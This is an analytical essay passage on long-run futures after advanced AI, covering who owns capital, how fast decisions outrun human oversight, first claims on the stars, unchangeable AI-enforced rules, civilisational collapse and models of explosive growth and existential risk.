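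Whether this would disempower humans depends on who the newcomers are. The industrialists who displaced the aristocracy were people who could own property. If the law treats every AI system as somebody's property and the systems obey their owners, wealth that one human loses goes to another. Total human ownership declines only if AI systems can keep what they earn. Millidge says there is little direct economic reason to build such independent systems, though they might arise by mistake, through malice or because companies gradually gave their agents more freedom. His argument is therefore a good reason to be careful about letting AI own property, but a weaker reason to expect humans to lose all their capital.

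Government policy could also limit the leak. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems take the profits makes no difference to inequality within a country. A simulation of foreign ownership therefore gives a rough idea of what autonomous AI owners might do. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, foreign owners who reinvest untaxed profits from an automated economy eventually hold about 70 per cent of its capital. If they have enough pricing power to collect a quarter of all output, their share reaches about 80 per cent. Combining a levy on digital services with a withholding tax lowers that share to the low forties.

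Property might also not survive. *on owning galaxies* argues that property rights always depend on force, and that a superintelligence would have no more reason to respect a share certificate than the Spanish had to respect the Aztecs' ownership of their gold. Even a superintelligence that cared about everyone would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth it found.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in the comments that AI might instead be aligned with a developer-written document telling it to serve its users well and obey national law. Governments and companies would then consult such systems about how to avoid disaster, and the new economy would grow out of the old one. Money could then keep its value, partly because nobody would have had time to replace it. This seems the more likely outcome if AI reliably does what its overseers intend, since many of them would be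 rich.

### Owning a moon

Alexander is much less worried about ending up poor. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* addresses well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear joining a "permanent underclass" unless they get rich before AI replaces them. He thinks most futures lead to either annihilation or abundance for everyone, with only "a tiny shoreline" of possibilities in between where a few oligarchs capture everything. He says people would be fine even then, because Anthropic's Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, so at worst they would each own a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies.

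Alexander is partly joking, but this is a reasonable answer to the fear of poverty. It doesn't answer the fear of being unable to act, because someone given a moon by an oligarch might have a wonderful life and no influence on what happened anywhere else.

Alexander comes close to accepting this. He argues that if the next few years are the last chance to become rich, they are also the last chance to make a mark on the world, because anyone who could change the world later could get paid to do it or not to do it. He concludes that people should use these years to do something worth remembering. If the argument is sound, people born afterwards would have no such chance, however much they owned.

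### Could people get their share back?

A government could in principle reverse the economic form of inability by taxing the owners and giving everyone else some capital. L Rudolf L thinks this is unlikely. Large reductions in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and almost never from a deliberate political choice. Countries competing for AI investment would also be reluctant to upset investors.

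Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about countries that remain democracies. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage hard work and enterprise, but that reason would disappear once machines did both. Voters also tend to think inherited wealth is less deserved than wages. Still, taxing capital would slow growth more than it does today, because growth would depend on how much people saved.

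Trammell and Patel see the mobility of capital as the most worrying obstacle. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. At a return of 5 per cent a year, it takes about a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the capital. At 100 per cent a year, it takes one year. Robot factories would also not need skilled local workers, so they could go almost anywhere. At present, other countries can pressure a tax haven because its economy is small. But a haven that attracted most of the world's robots could outgrow all its critics combined, and they could then no longer pressure it.

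A national tax might therefore fail within a few years. A global tax would need the agreement of the countries with the most to gain from staying out, and that would be easier to get before any of them had pulled far ahead.

What people receive also matters, because a basic income leaves them dependent on whoever pays it. Both a basic income that rises with the returns to capital and a direct grant of capital could reduce inequality, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. But Trammell and Patel argue that only redistributing capital would keep power widely spread. A shareholder can vote against a merger or lend money to a protest movement, whereas someone on a basic income can do much less, and might do nothing for fear of losing the payments.

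Trammell and Patel add that people who are no longer needed for production may still be able to cause destruction, which could give them some bargaining power. They hope for a system in which this power is large enough to earn people a say but too small to cripple the world. That is a narrow target, because a society that protects itself well against home-made pathogens and sabotage also removes most of the bargaining power those threats gave people.

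### Decisions too fast to follow

Someone with plenty of property might still be too slow to use it. Suppose AI systems think and negotiate a thousand times faster than people. While a minister slept for eight hours, the systems would do what would take human diplomats eleven months of round-the-clock work. During a four-week parliamentary debate, they would do about 77 years of such work.

The number of decisions is as much of a problem as their speed. Imagine a system that makes a million decisions a day, of which one in 100,000 is a serious mistake. A human reviewer who spends ten minutes on each decision can check 48 in a working day. A hundred reviewers would find a mistake about once every three weeks, and the system would make more than 200 in that time. Checking every decision would take about 21,000 reviewers, all of whom would need to understand what they were reading.

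Delay matters most when the thing people want to change is growing. If a new kind of AI-run company doubles in size every month, and parliament takes ten months to notice it, debate it and pass a law, the company will have grown about a thousandfold by then. A fine that would have ruined it at the start might then be negligible.

People could respond by appointing loyal AI deputies that work at the same speed. This would preserve a good deal of human influence, since different instructions would still lead to different results. But people have to give the instructions in advance, and they often discover what they want only when they face a choice. For example, a minister might tell a deputy to avoid war and never give up a certain port. If the other side offers peace in exchange for the port while the minister is asleep, the deputy has to guess which instruction matters more. By the time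 the minister wakes up, many other agreements may depend on its answer.

This kind of inability is easier to reverse than most, because people can require machines to wait. A treaty could impose a 30-day pause before any transfer of territory, much as stock exchanges already stop trading when prices fall too quickly. But a country that waits alone may lose to one that doesn't, so a pause works best when rivals adopt it together. It would also have to include some way of making the decision comprehensible, or people could still not understand it after 30 days.

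No rule could remove the delay in communicating across interstellar distances. A settlement 100 light years away would wait 200 years for the answer to a question. Whoever sent the settlers would mostly influence them before the ship left.

### First claims on the stars

Space settlement could make an unequal distribution of power permanent even if nobody intended it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill considers the possibility of defence dominance, where star systems would be much easier to defend than to conquer. On Earth, defensive advantages such as castles and trenches have lasted only until someone found a new way to attack. If defence still had the advantage at technological maturity, there would be no new methods of attack left to discover, and whoever first held a star system could keep it indefinitely.

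The method of allocation would then matter a great deal. If the rule were "finders keepers", the stars would go to whoever was most powerful when settlement began. An auction would favour the richest and extend the inequalities of one moment on Earth to the rest of the universe. People could also base the rule on a mistaken principle. Owners might later trade or give away some of their stars, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

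A permanent inability to act could come soon after a singularity, because starting to settle the universe might take little energy by the standards of an advanced civilisation. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe how this might be done with technology they thought compatible with known physics. Machines would dismantle Mercury and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. They would start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to mine material for more collectors, which would let them mine faster. Dismantling Mercury this way would take about 31 years.

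The collectors would then power launchers that fired probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe would carry a rocket to slow it down and a machine, weighing as little as 30 grams, that could copy itself from local materials on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how long the collectors would take to supply enough energy for all the launches, assuming the collectors captured a third of the Sun's output and the launchers wasted half the energy.

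| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all launches, 30-gram machine | Time to power all launches, 500-tonne machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

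The six-hour figure depends on the tiny machine, which nobody knows how to build. Armstrong and Sandberg treat 500 tonnes as a conservative upper limit, based on a 1980 design. If the machines are that heavy, a rush to claim the universe within hours looks much less plausible, though even 11,400 years is short compared with the journeys. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) still accepts that such probes are feasible and need fairly little energy, but adds that a change in our understanding of physics or cosmology could dramatically change that assessment.

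A faster rival could also overcome a head start. If one group launches at half the speed of light and a rival launches a century later at 99 per cent of it, the rival overtakes after about 100 light years. Even a group that launched at 99 per cent would lose a century's lead to a rival travelling at 99.9 per cent after about 11,000 light years, well short of the nearest large galaxy. So the fastest group would get the distant galaxies, even if an earlier one got the nearby stars. This gives people some time to agree on rules, provided that nobody blocks later launches from the solar system.

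The expansion of space sets a final limit on what anyone can reach. Even a signal sent today at the speed of light could reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years, according to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021). Less than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can currently observe are that close, and the number within reach keeps shrinking. In about 150 billion years, each group of galaxies will be cut off from all the others. These figures assume that the expansion will continue to accelerate, as the standard model of cosmology predicts, but Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on this.

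Apart from competition with rivals, people have almost no reason to hurry to expand into space. A signal that leaves one year later ends up reaching about one light year less far, measured in today's distances, which reduces the volume within reach by only about one part in 5.5 billion. A thousand years of discussion about how to divide the stars would therefore put roughly 0.00002 per cent of them out of reach. If everyone kept an agreement to wait, they would lose almost nothing.

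The reachable universe contains at least 10²¹ stars. Shared equally among ten billion people, that would be 100 billion stars each, or a bit less than half the number in the Milky Way. A society that stayed at home while others settled the rest would keep one star. Its members might be as free and happy as before, but if defence were dominant, they could change what happened elsewhere only by persuading the owners. Once the expansion of the universe had separated the groups of galaxies, nobody could even send a message to another group, and this is the only inability described here that physics would make irreversible.

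### Rules that their authors can't correct

People can also deliberately give up their ability to act by making a rule that nobody can change. AI systems that enforced a constitution forever could make such a rule far more binding than a written document alone. The people who made the rule might be alive, well informed and unanimous that it was a mistake, yet unable to correct it.

For example, two powers might agree to destroy any large, unregistered computer because one of them once used such a machine to design weapons. Three hundred years later, a group of digital minds flees persecution and hides in such a computer. Neither power wants to destroy them. The AI systems that enforce the treaty understand the argument for sparing the minds and may even agree with it, but the powers built these systems to ignore requests for exceptions because each feared the other would make dishonest ones.

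Long agreements probably contain some mistakes. If a treaty has 100 clauses and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being seriously wrong, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is. An ordinary legislature repairs such mistakes as it finds them. The drafters of an unchangeable treaty have to get every clause right the first time, including those about technologies that nobody has invented yet.

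Allowing amendments helps only if people can pass them. If 200 settlements must all agree to an amendment, and each has an independent 98 per cent chance of supporting it, the chance of unanimity is less than 2 per cent. If only three-quarters of them had to agree, the same amendment would almost certainly pass.

The United States had this problem under its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, which required every state to agree to any amendment. In 1781 Congress asked for the power to tax imports. Twelve of the thirteen states agreed, but Rhode Island refused, so the proposal failed. The delegates who wrote the 1787 constitution ignored the old rule and declared that nine states would be enough to ratify the new one. If loyal AI systems had been enforcing the Articles, the delegates could not have done this.

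There are still good reasons to want rules that are hard to change. MacAskill notes in Forethought's essay that countries might use AI-enforced treaties to avoid war and economic conflict, though these needn't last indefinitely. An expiry date would let people correct mistakes, but it could also weaken the treaty. If an arms ban ends after a hundred years, each side has a reason to prepare for year 101. The parties could reduce this problem by renewing the treaty every ten years for another hundred, so that it would end only decades after someone declined to renew it.

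### Collapse and a second attempt

A catastrophe could also remove everyone's means of acting at once. MacAskill examines what might follow if a war or an engineered pandemic destroyed an advanced civilisation after the arrival of superintelligence. The survivors would be free and might know what they wanted, but they would have no power stations, satellites or working AI. But their labour would be valuable again, so ordinary people might have more influence over their rulers than before the disaster.

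MacAskill thinks this kind of inability would usually be temporary. Even if a catastrophe killed 99.9 per cent of people and left eight million alive, he puts the chance that civilisation would eventually return to today's level of technology at well above 95 per cent. The lasting danger is that the survivors' descendants would have to develop advanced AI again, and might fail the second time. He calls this "Sisyphus risk", after the man in Greek myth who had to push a boulder up a hill forever.

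In MacAskill's model, *p* is the chance of an existential catastrophe during the first attempt, such as extinction or a permanent AI takeover. If civilisation survives that attempt, *q* is the chance of a later setback that returns technology to the level of at least a century earlier. If the second attempt is as dangerous as the first, and civilisation faces at most one setback, the total risk is

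p + (1 − p) × q × p.

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, or 17 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of a setback, the second attempt adds 1.4 percentage points and brings the total to 18.4 per cent. If civilisation can collapse and rebuild any number of times, the total becomes

p / (1 − (1 − p) × q).

This hardly changes the result when setbacks are rare, but if *q* is 50 per cent, the total rises to about 29 per cent.

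This adds little to the total risk but a lot to the risk from some causes. Ord gave a nuclear war only about a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe directly. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear war that causes a setback after the arrival of advanced AI, and a 10 per cent chance of failure in the second attempt, the indirect risk is 0.5 per cent, five times the direct one. MacAskill also suspects that our society is handling AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar. He illustrates this with a 5 per cent risk in the first attempt and 20 per cent in the second. A 10 per cent chance of a setback would then add about two percentage points. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* divides the path back into more stages, from a struggle for survival through preindustrial and industrial societies to settlement of other planets and stars, so each step can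 have its own probability.

The danger of a second attempt depends partly on what survived. MacAskill expects most knowledge about alignment to disappear, because unpowered solid-state drives may lose data within years, old AI systems would need chips that nobody could make, and much of researchers' knowledge is only in their heads. Putz replied that people in a rebuilt civilisation would have strong scientific and commercial reasons to recover the old knowledge, especially once their own technology was close to producing advanced AI. They would also know from the ruins that such AI was possible, which might make them more careful or lead them to start racing to build it sooner.

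Another commenter distinguished risks that depend on chance from those that reflect our ignorance. Suppose someone has a coin with either two heads or two tails, and doesn't know which. If it lands heads once, it will always land heads. Alignment may be similar. If it is easy, a civilisation that solved it once would probably solve it again. A pandemic is more like an ordinary coin toss, since surviving one is weaker evidence of surviving the next. The formula treats all of the first risk as chance, so it probably overstates the danger of repeating the attempt.

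The chance of a setback may also be lower than 10 per cent. As one reader pointed out, robots don't catch diseases or need farms, and a few surviving AI systems could preserve expertise in nearly every field. Much of the economy might therefore recover quickly even from a pandemic that killed most people. A war that destroyed chip factories and data centres would be harder to recover from. Settlements around distant stars would make a total collapse even less likely, because a disaster in one would rarely reach the others.

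The most serious objection concerns when the first attempt ends. MacAskill initially defined its end as robust security, something like stable, aligned superintelligence and reasonably good global governance. Most of his examples of later setbacks, however, happen soon after artificial general intelligence arrives, and that milestone is much easier to reach than robust security. If the first attempt ends only when civilisation is robustly secure, a 10 per cent chance of a later collapse is hard to believe, since preventing collapse is a large part of what security means. If it ends when AI first matches people, 10 per cent is more plausible, but much of the original danger still lies ahead, and a setback would interrupt the first attempt rather than follow it.

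MacAskill accepted the criticism and moved the end of the first attempt to when people have solved alignment, even for superintelligence. He expects this to happen before there is good global governance. In the period between the two, civilisation would know how to build safe superintelligence but could still destroy itself in a war. The value of *q* then depends mainly on how long that period lasts and how many separate powers could start such a war.

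## Will growth explode, and where would it stop?

How long civilisation stays in danger after superintelligence arrives depends partly on how fast technology and output grow. Some forecasters expect the world economy to double every few years, or even every few weeks. Others expect a temporary boost from AI, or a continued slowdown. Even explosive growth would have to level off in the very long run because of physical limits.

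### One equation for several futures

Most of these forecasts fit a single equation. If *Y* is the world's yearly output, suppose that

dY/dt = aY¹⁺ᵇ.

The growth rate is then aYᵇ, where *a* sets the pace and *b* sets how the growth rate changes as the economy grows. If *b* is 0, the growth rate is the same at every size, and growth is exponential. At 3 per cent a year, output doubles about every 23 years.

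If *b* is above 0, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. Output then passes every finite level within a time of

1 / (b × current growth rate).

With 3 per cent growth and *b* at 1, the economy would reach infinite size in about 33 years. The first doubling takes nearly 17 years, the next about 8 and the one after that about 4. Each takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many of them fit into 33 years. With *b* at 0.5, reaching infinity takes 67 years. With *b* at 0.01, it takes more than 3,000 years, and for the first few centuries the economy would be hard to tell from one growing exponentially.

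The usual reason for expecting *b* to be above 0 is that ideas can spread without anyone having to give them up. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment raises each of the four to two units. Twice as many workers, machines and skills would double output, and technology that is twice as good doubles it again, so output reaches 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, which takes each input from 2 to 6 and output to 36. After another generation, output reaches 1,764. If technology had stayed fixed, output would only have doubled each generation.

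The economist Robert Solow joked about such infinities that it is one thing to predict that a quantity will eventually pass any limit, and another to predict that it will do so "before Christmas". The equation assumes that discoveries spread instantly, but real inventions take time to adopt, and any fixed delay keeps output finite. It also ignores natural resources. When Roodman added a stock of resources that production uses up, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. The equation must therefore have stopped describing the world by the date when it gives infinite output, and it can't predict what would happen instead.

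In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to population estimates going back to the birth of Jesus. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date they apparently meant as a joke. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and halved over the next half-century.

### Twelve thousand years of growth

Economic growth has accelerated over history. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that world output first grew by more than 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. Researchers disagree about whether this was one long acceleration or a few sudden jumps.

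Robin Hanson favours the view that growth speeds up in jumps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes history as a series of economies, each growing at a steady rate until a much faster one overtook it.

| Growth mode | When it began to dominate | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 4900 BCE | 909 years |
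| Industry | about 2020 | 6.3 years |

The date for industry looks late because the industrial mode replaces the farming mode very gradually in Hanson's model. If another mode sped up growth as much as earlier ones did, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought this could happen within a century. The range is narrow only because it is based on three earlier jumps, one of which starts from the growth of animal brains.

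This version of the model predicted that growth would move towards a doubling every 6.3 years, but on Roodman's figures output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. Hanson also fitted a version with four modes, in which output doubles every 15 years in the latest mode. That is closer to what happened, but this version makes the next mode much harder to predict, with possible doubling times ranging from under three weeks to four years.

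Roodman tested the smoother view by fitting a model that allows for random shocks, such as plagues, to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the fitted model, output reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, give or take 16 years. If the model is right, the chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* notes that the same model gives an even chance that growth will reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2043.

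In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman put *b* at about 0.55. With that value, the simple equation reaches infinity 28 years after 2019 only if output was growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. It was growing by a little over half that, which would put the infinity about 50 years away. Roodman's full model is more complicated, but it also fits recent history poorly. Growth was faster than the model predicts in the nineteenth century and has been slower than it predicts since 1990.

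Davidson attributes the slowdown to falling birth rates. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, which broke the loop. Income per person in those countries has since grown by about 2 per cent a year. AI that could replace human workers and researchers might restore the loop, because a richer economy could build more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

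Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year and concludes that it is plausible this century "but far from certain". Stagnation is also plausible, because ideas are getting harder to find and slower population growth will mean fewer new researchers. In the main expert survey Davidson found, every respondent was at least 90 per cent confident that income per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average until 2100. The survey did not mention advanced AI or the long acceleration of growth before 1900, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if machines could do all human work.

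### Why growth might not explode

Much of the ancient data may be worthless. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traces one influential set of population estimates, for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, so it could have been a one-off change.

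Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *b* equals 1, even though any value above 0 leads to infinity. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, conceded that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show much, but argued that the better data since 1500 still fit a continuous acceleration. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky calls the whole record a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

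Whether or not Garfinkel is right, the forecast depends mainly on what AI can do. If he is, nobody can extend a 12,000-year curve into the future, but the Industrial Revolution still shows that a new technology can raise the growth rate many times over.

Vinding, in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, gives more weight to recent decades. He notes that growth since 1980 has fallen further and further below what Roodman's model predicts, and that most economists expect it to keep falling. Davidson's broken loop could explain that decline, but predicting an explosion requires separate evidence that AI will repair the loop. Later evidence undercuts Vinding's argument that the rapid growth in computing power for the largest AI training runs didn't seem to have continued after 2018. In 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reported that this computing power had grown by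 a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010.

Research also gets harder as it goes on. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers had to spend vastly more on research to keep to Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a chip can do, because their research became 18 times less productive. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s.

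AI could supply far more research effort, but more effort also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. One estimate for the American economy implies that a 1,000-fold increase in research effort eventually makes the economy about nine times as productive. Growth can still explode under that estimate if the extra output pays for enough additional AI researchers.

Samuel Hammond doubts that it would. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), he objects to models in which AI replaces all labour, so that output depends only on technology and capital:

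Y = AKᵅ.

Here *K* is capital, including AI workers, and *A* is the level of technology. With technology fixed, growth fades if α is even slightly below 1, and output accelerates toward infinity if α is slightly above 1. Hammond calls this a knife edge and doubts that anyone should base a forecast on it.

In the 2023 paper Hammond was answering, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that growth can be hyperbolic even if α stays below 1, because technology improves too. If returns to research are 0.32, the figure behind the ninefold estimate above, any α above 0.68 is enough, which is a wide range rather than a knife-edge. Hammond replies that 0.32 comes from past experience and would probably fall towards zero as AI researchers multiplied. This seems a better objection than the knife-edge one, since nobody has seen research effort grow a thousandfold in a few years. The knife-edge objection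 also applies to steady growth, because in the equation for *Y*, growth stays constant only if *b* is exactly 0 or something outside the equation, such as population, keeps it constant.

Hammond also questions whether demand would keep up. A pizzeria might keep getting more efficient as it grows, but eventually people have had enough pizza and want hamburgers, and better pizza ovens don't help much with those. He expects AI to cause a series of such spurts, which would add up to a fast but temporary rise in growth. He does expect an intelligence explosion and much faster science, but he finds it hard to imagine an economy growing by 30 per cent a year for long.

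### How much faster is AI research getting?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, whereas the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold, and each unit of it does about 10 times as much work as a year earlier. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold each year. This growth barely affects total research effort while AI does little of the research. But if AI matched the contribution of all human researchers in one year and the trends continued, it would contribute 25 times as much the next.

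MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the effect to be uneven. Mathematics and computer science could move very quickly, but new drugs would still have to go through trials. If a drug takes ten years to develop and AI cuts one year of design work to a day, development still takes about nine years.

The best measurements so far come from one company, Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the non-profit AI evaluator METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and very tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. METR was confident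 that a faster build-up of computing power was not the cause.

Anthropic staff gave much higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these quick polls as very weak evidence. Even if the staff were right, a company can't improve its models 12 times as fast if its experiments still have to wait for the same computers.

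The estimate of a doubling could also be too high or too low. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

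So far, AI mostly helps people with research instead of doing it alone. In McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Infobae reports that METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. METR also found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

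One doubling in speed fits both a hyperbolic path and a single jump to a faster steady rate. To tell them apart, researchers need to know whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the conditions for an explosion from the speed at which AI takes over research tasks. Researchers can observe that speed now, so they could test for an explosion before AI does all the research.

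### From faster research to a faster economy

A laboratory can double its rate of progress without any visible effect on world output. Developers have to find customers for new models, and those customers may need new factories, permits or power lines before they can produce more. Hanson points out that parts of the economy often grow much faster than the whole, but almost always slow down when the rest can't keep up. For decades, computer hardware improved with a doubling time of one to two years, but the world economy didn't grow at that rate. Very rarely, a fast-growing part changes the rest of the economy so much that the whole economy grows at its rate.

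National statistics would give little warning of a growth explosion. Suppose an AI-run sector makes up 0.1 per cent of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. Total growth is about 3.1 per cent in the first year, too small a change to notice, but it reaches 12 per cent in the eighth year and 45 per cent in the eleventh. Ordinary growth today is therefore as compatible with an explosion within about a decade as with a sector that stops doubling in year six because it runs out of electricity.

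Economists can't yet say whether growth is likely to explode. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research together with feedback from the wider economy, but leaves it to later work to estimate whether the acceleration would sustain itself.

### Where growth would stop

Exponential growth can't last either, even at today's modest rates, as Karnofsky argued in his 2021 essay *This Can't Go On*. At 2 per cent a year, output would be about 10⁸⁶ times as large after 10,000 years. The galaxy contains roughly 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support 10¹⁶ economies the size of today's. People can make atoms more valuable by rearranging them, for example by turning sand into computer chips, but there is presumably some limit to what one atom can do. Most of the galaxy would also be too far away to reach within 10,000 years.

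Limits on energy would apply much sooner. Vinding describes a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumed that energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, or tenfold every century. At that rate, solar panels would have to cover all the Earth's land in less than 350 years and the oceans too within 400. After about 1,350 years, people would be using all the energy the Sun emits. Fusion power wouldn't help, because the reactors would soon have to produce more power than the Sun.

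Faster growth reaches the same limit earlier. If energy use grew by 30 per cent a year, people would need the Sun's whole output in about 120 years, so they would have to make the decisions of many centuries within roughly one long lifetime. If it doubled every two weeks, they would need it in less than two years. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed 31 years for dismantling Mercury to build solar collectors, so energy use couldn't keep doubling that fast all the way to the limit. Economic output might grow faster than energy use for a while, but many machines have little room to become more efficient. Electric motors, for example, already turn about 90 per cent of the energy they use into motion.

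After that, the only way to get much more energy and matter is to expand into space. Nothing travels faster than light, so a civilisation spreading in all directions at a fixed speed *v* can have reached, after *t* years, a volume of at most

V = (4/3)π(vt)³.

The volume settlers have reached grows with the cube of time, as Sandberg noted, so its growth rate is 3/*t*. That is 3 per cent a year after a century, 0.3 per cent after a thousand years and 0.03 per cent after ten thousand. Settlers who travel twice as fast reach eight times the volume, but that volume grows by the same percentage each year. If output is proportional to volume, its annual growth falls below 2 per cent after 150 years.

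Cubic growth follows the same equation as the economic explosion, with *b* at −1/3. The settled region grows only at its edge, which makes up a shrinking share of the whole.

Growth with the cube of time is an upper limit. Most of the galaxy's stars lie in a fairly thin disc, so once settlers had spread beyond its thickness, the number of stars within reach would grow more like the square of time. Beyond the galaxy they would cross mostly empty space, and the accelerating expansion of the universe would eventually put everything else out of reach. Output could grow faster than territory if larger civilisations used their resources better. But even if output rose with the square of the volume, its growth rate would be 6/*t*, which also falls towards zero. If output were proportional to volume, a civilisation that had been expanding for a million years would grow about as slowly as Hanson's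 hunters did.

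## How does the growth path change when the decisive choices fall?

If growth explodes and then levels off, civilisation has a short period of rapid invention followed by a very long one in which technology hardly changes. Failures that begin after the singularity are worth planning for only if a substantial share of the total danger falls in the long period. That share depends on where the danger comes from as well as on the growth curve.

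### Danger from inventing and danger from waiting

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguish "transition risk", the danger of inventing things, from "state risk", the danger of living with what people have already invented. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain one that destroys civilisation, so transition risk ends if people stop inventing. Two nuclear powers could still blunder into war in any year, even if neither designs another weapon, which makes nuclear war a state risk.

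Some made-up numbers illustrate why the difference matters. Suppose technology doubles 60 times before it reaches its limit, and each doubling brings a 1 per cent chance of ruining civilisation. The chance of ruin before the plateau is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45 per cent.

On the plateau, suppose the chance of ruin is only one in a million each year. Over *n* = 1,000,000 years, it adds up to

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≈ 63 per cent.

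A civilisation that had just reached the plateau would therefore face more risk than it had already survived, although the risk in any single year would seem small. A civilisation that had not yet begun its first doubling would be more likely to fail before the plateau than after it. Of such civilisations, 45 per cent fail before the plateau, and about 35 per cent reach it but fail in the next million years.

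If the yearly risk on the plateau starts at one in a million but halves every 100,000 years, the chance of ruin after the plateau begins is about 13 per cent, even if civilisation could otherwise last forever. If the risk halves every 10,000 years, the chance is about 1.4 per cent. Most of the danger now comes before the plateau, although the growth curve is the same.

The yearly risk may well fall once there are no new weapons to upset the balance of power, because people would have a very long time to learn to manage the old ones. But the risk might also stop falling while it is still well above zero. Some threats may have no defence, or the defence may cost more than any one country or settlement will pay. People could also go on quarrelling and start wars with the weapons they already have.

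### Four paths

The speed of growth affects how much state risk people face on the way to the plateau. If technology doubled as often as an economy growing by 3 per cent a year, 60 doublings would take about 1,400 years. In an explosion, they might take 60 years. A transition risk of 1 per cent per doubling would add up to 45 per cent either way. But a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year would add up to about 75 per cent over 1,400 years and only about 6 per cent over 60 years.

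Speed also affects who makes the decisions.

| Path | When irreversible choices would cluster | Who would make them |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion, then plateau | During the explosion if inventing is the main danger; thinly across the plateau if waiting is | People alive during the explosion and their AI systems, or their distant successors |
| Explosion, then slow expansion through space | During the explosion, and again when settlers leave | Whoever controls the launches, then each settlement |
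| Steady exponential growth | Nowhere in particular for a thousand years or more | About fifty generations in turn |
| Stagnation | Nowhere, because the same dangers keep coming back | Every generation, including any that restarts growth |

On a plateau, later people would still face the dangers that don't depend on new technology, such as bad laws, cruel majorities and disputes over territory. These dangers could cause a late failure at any time, but people would rarely have to decide in a hurry.

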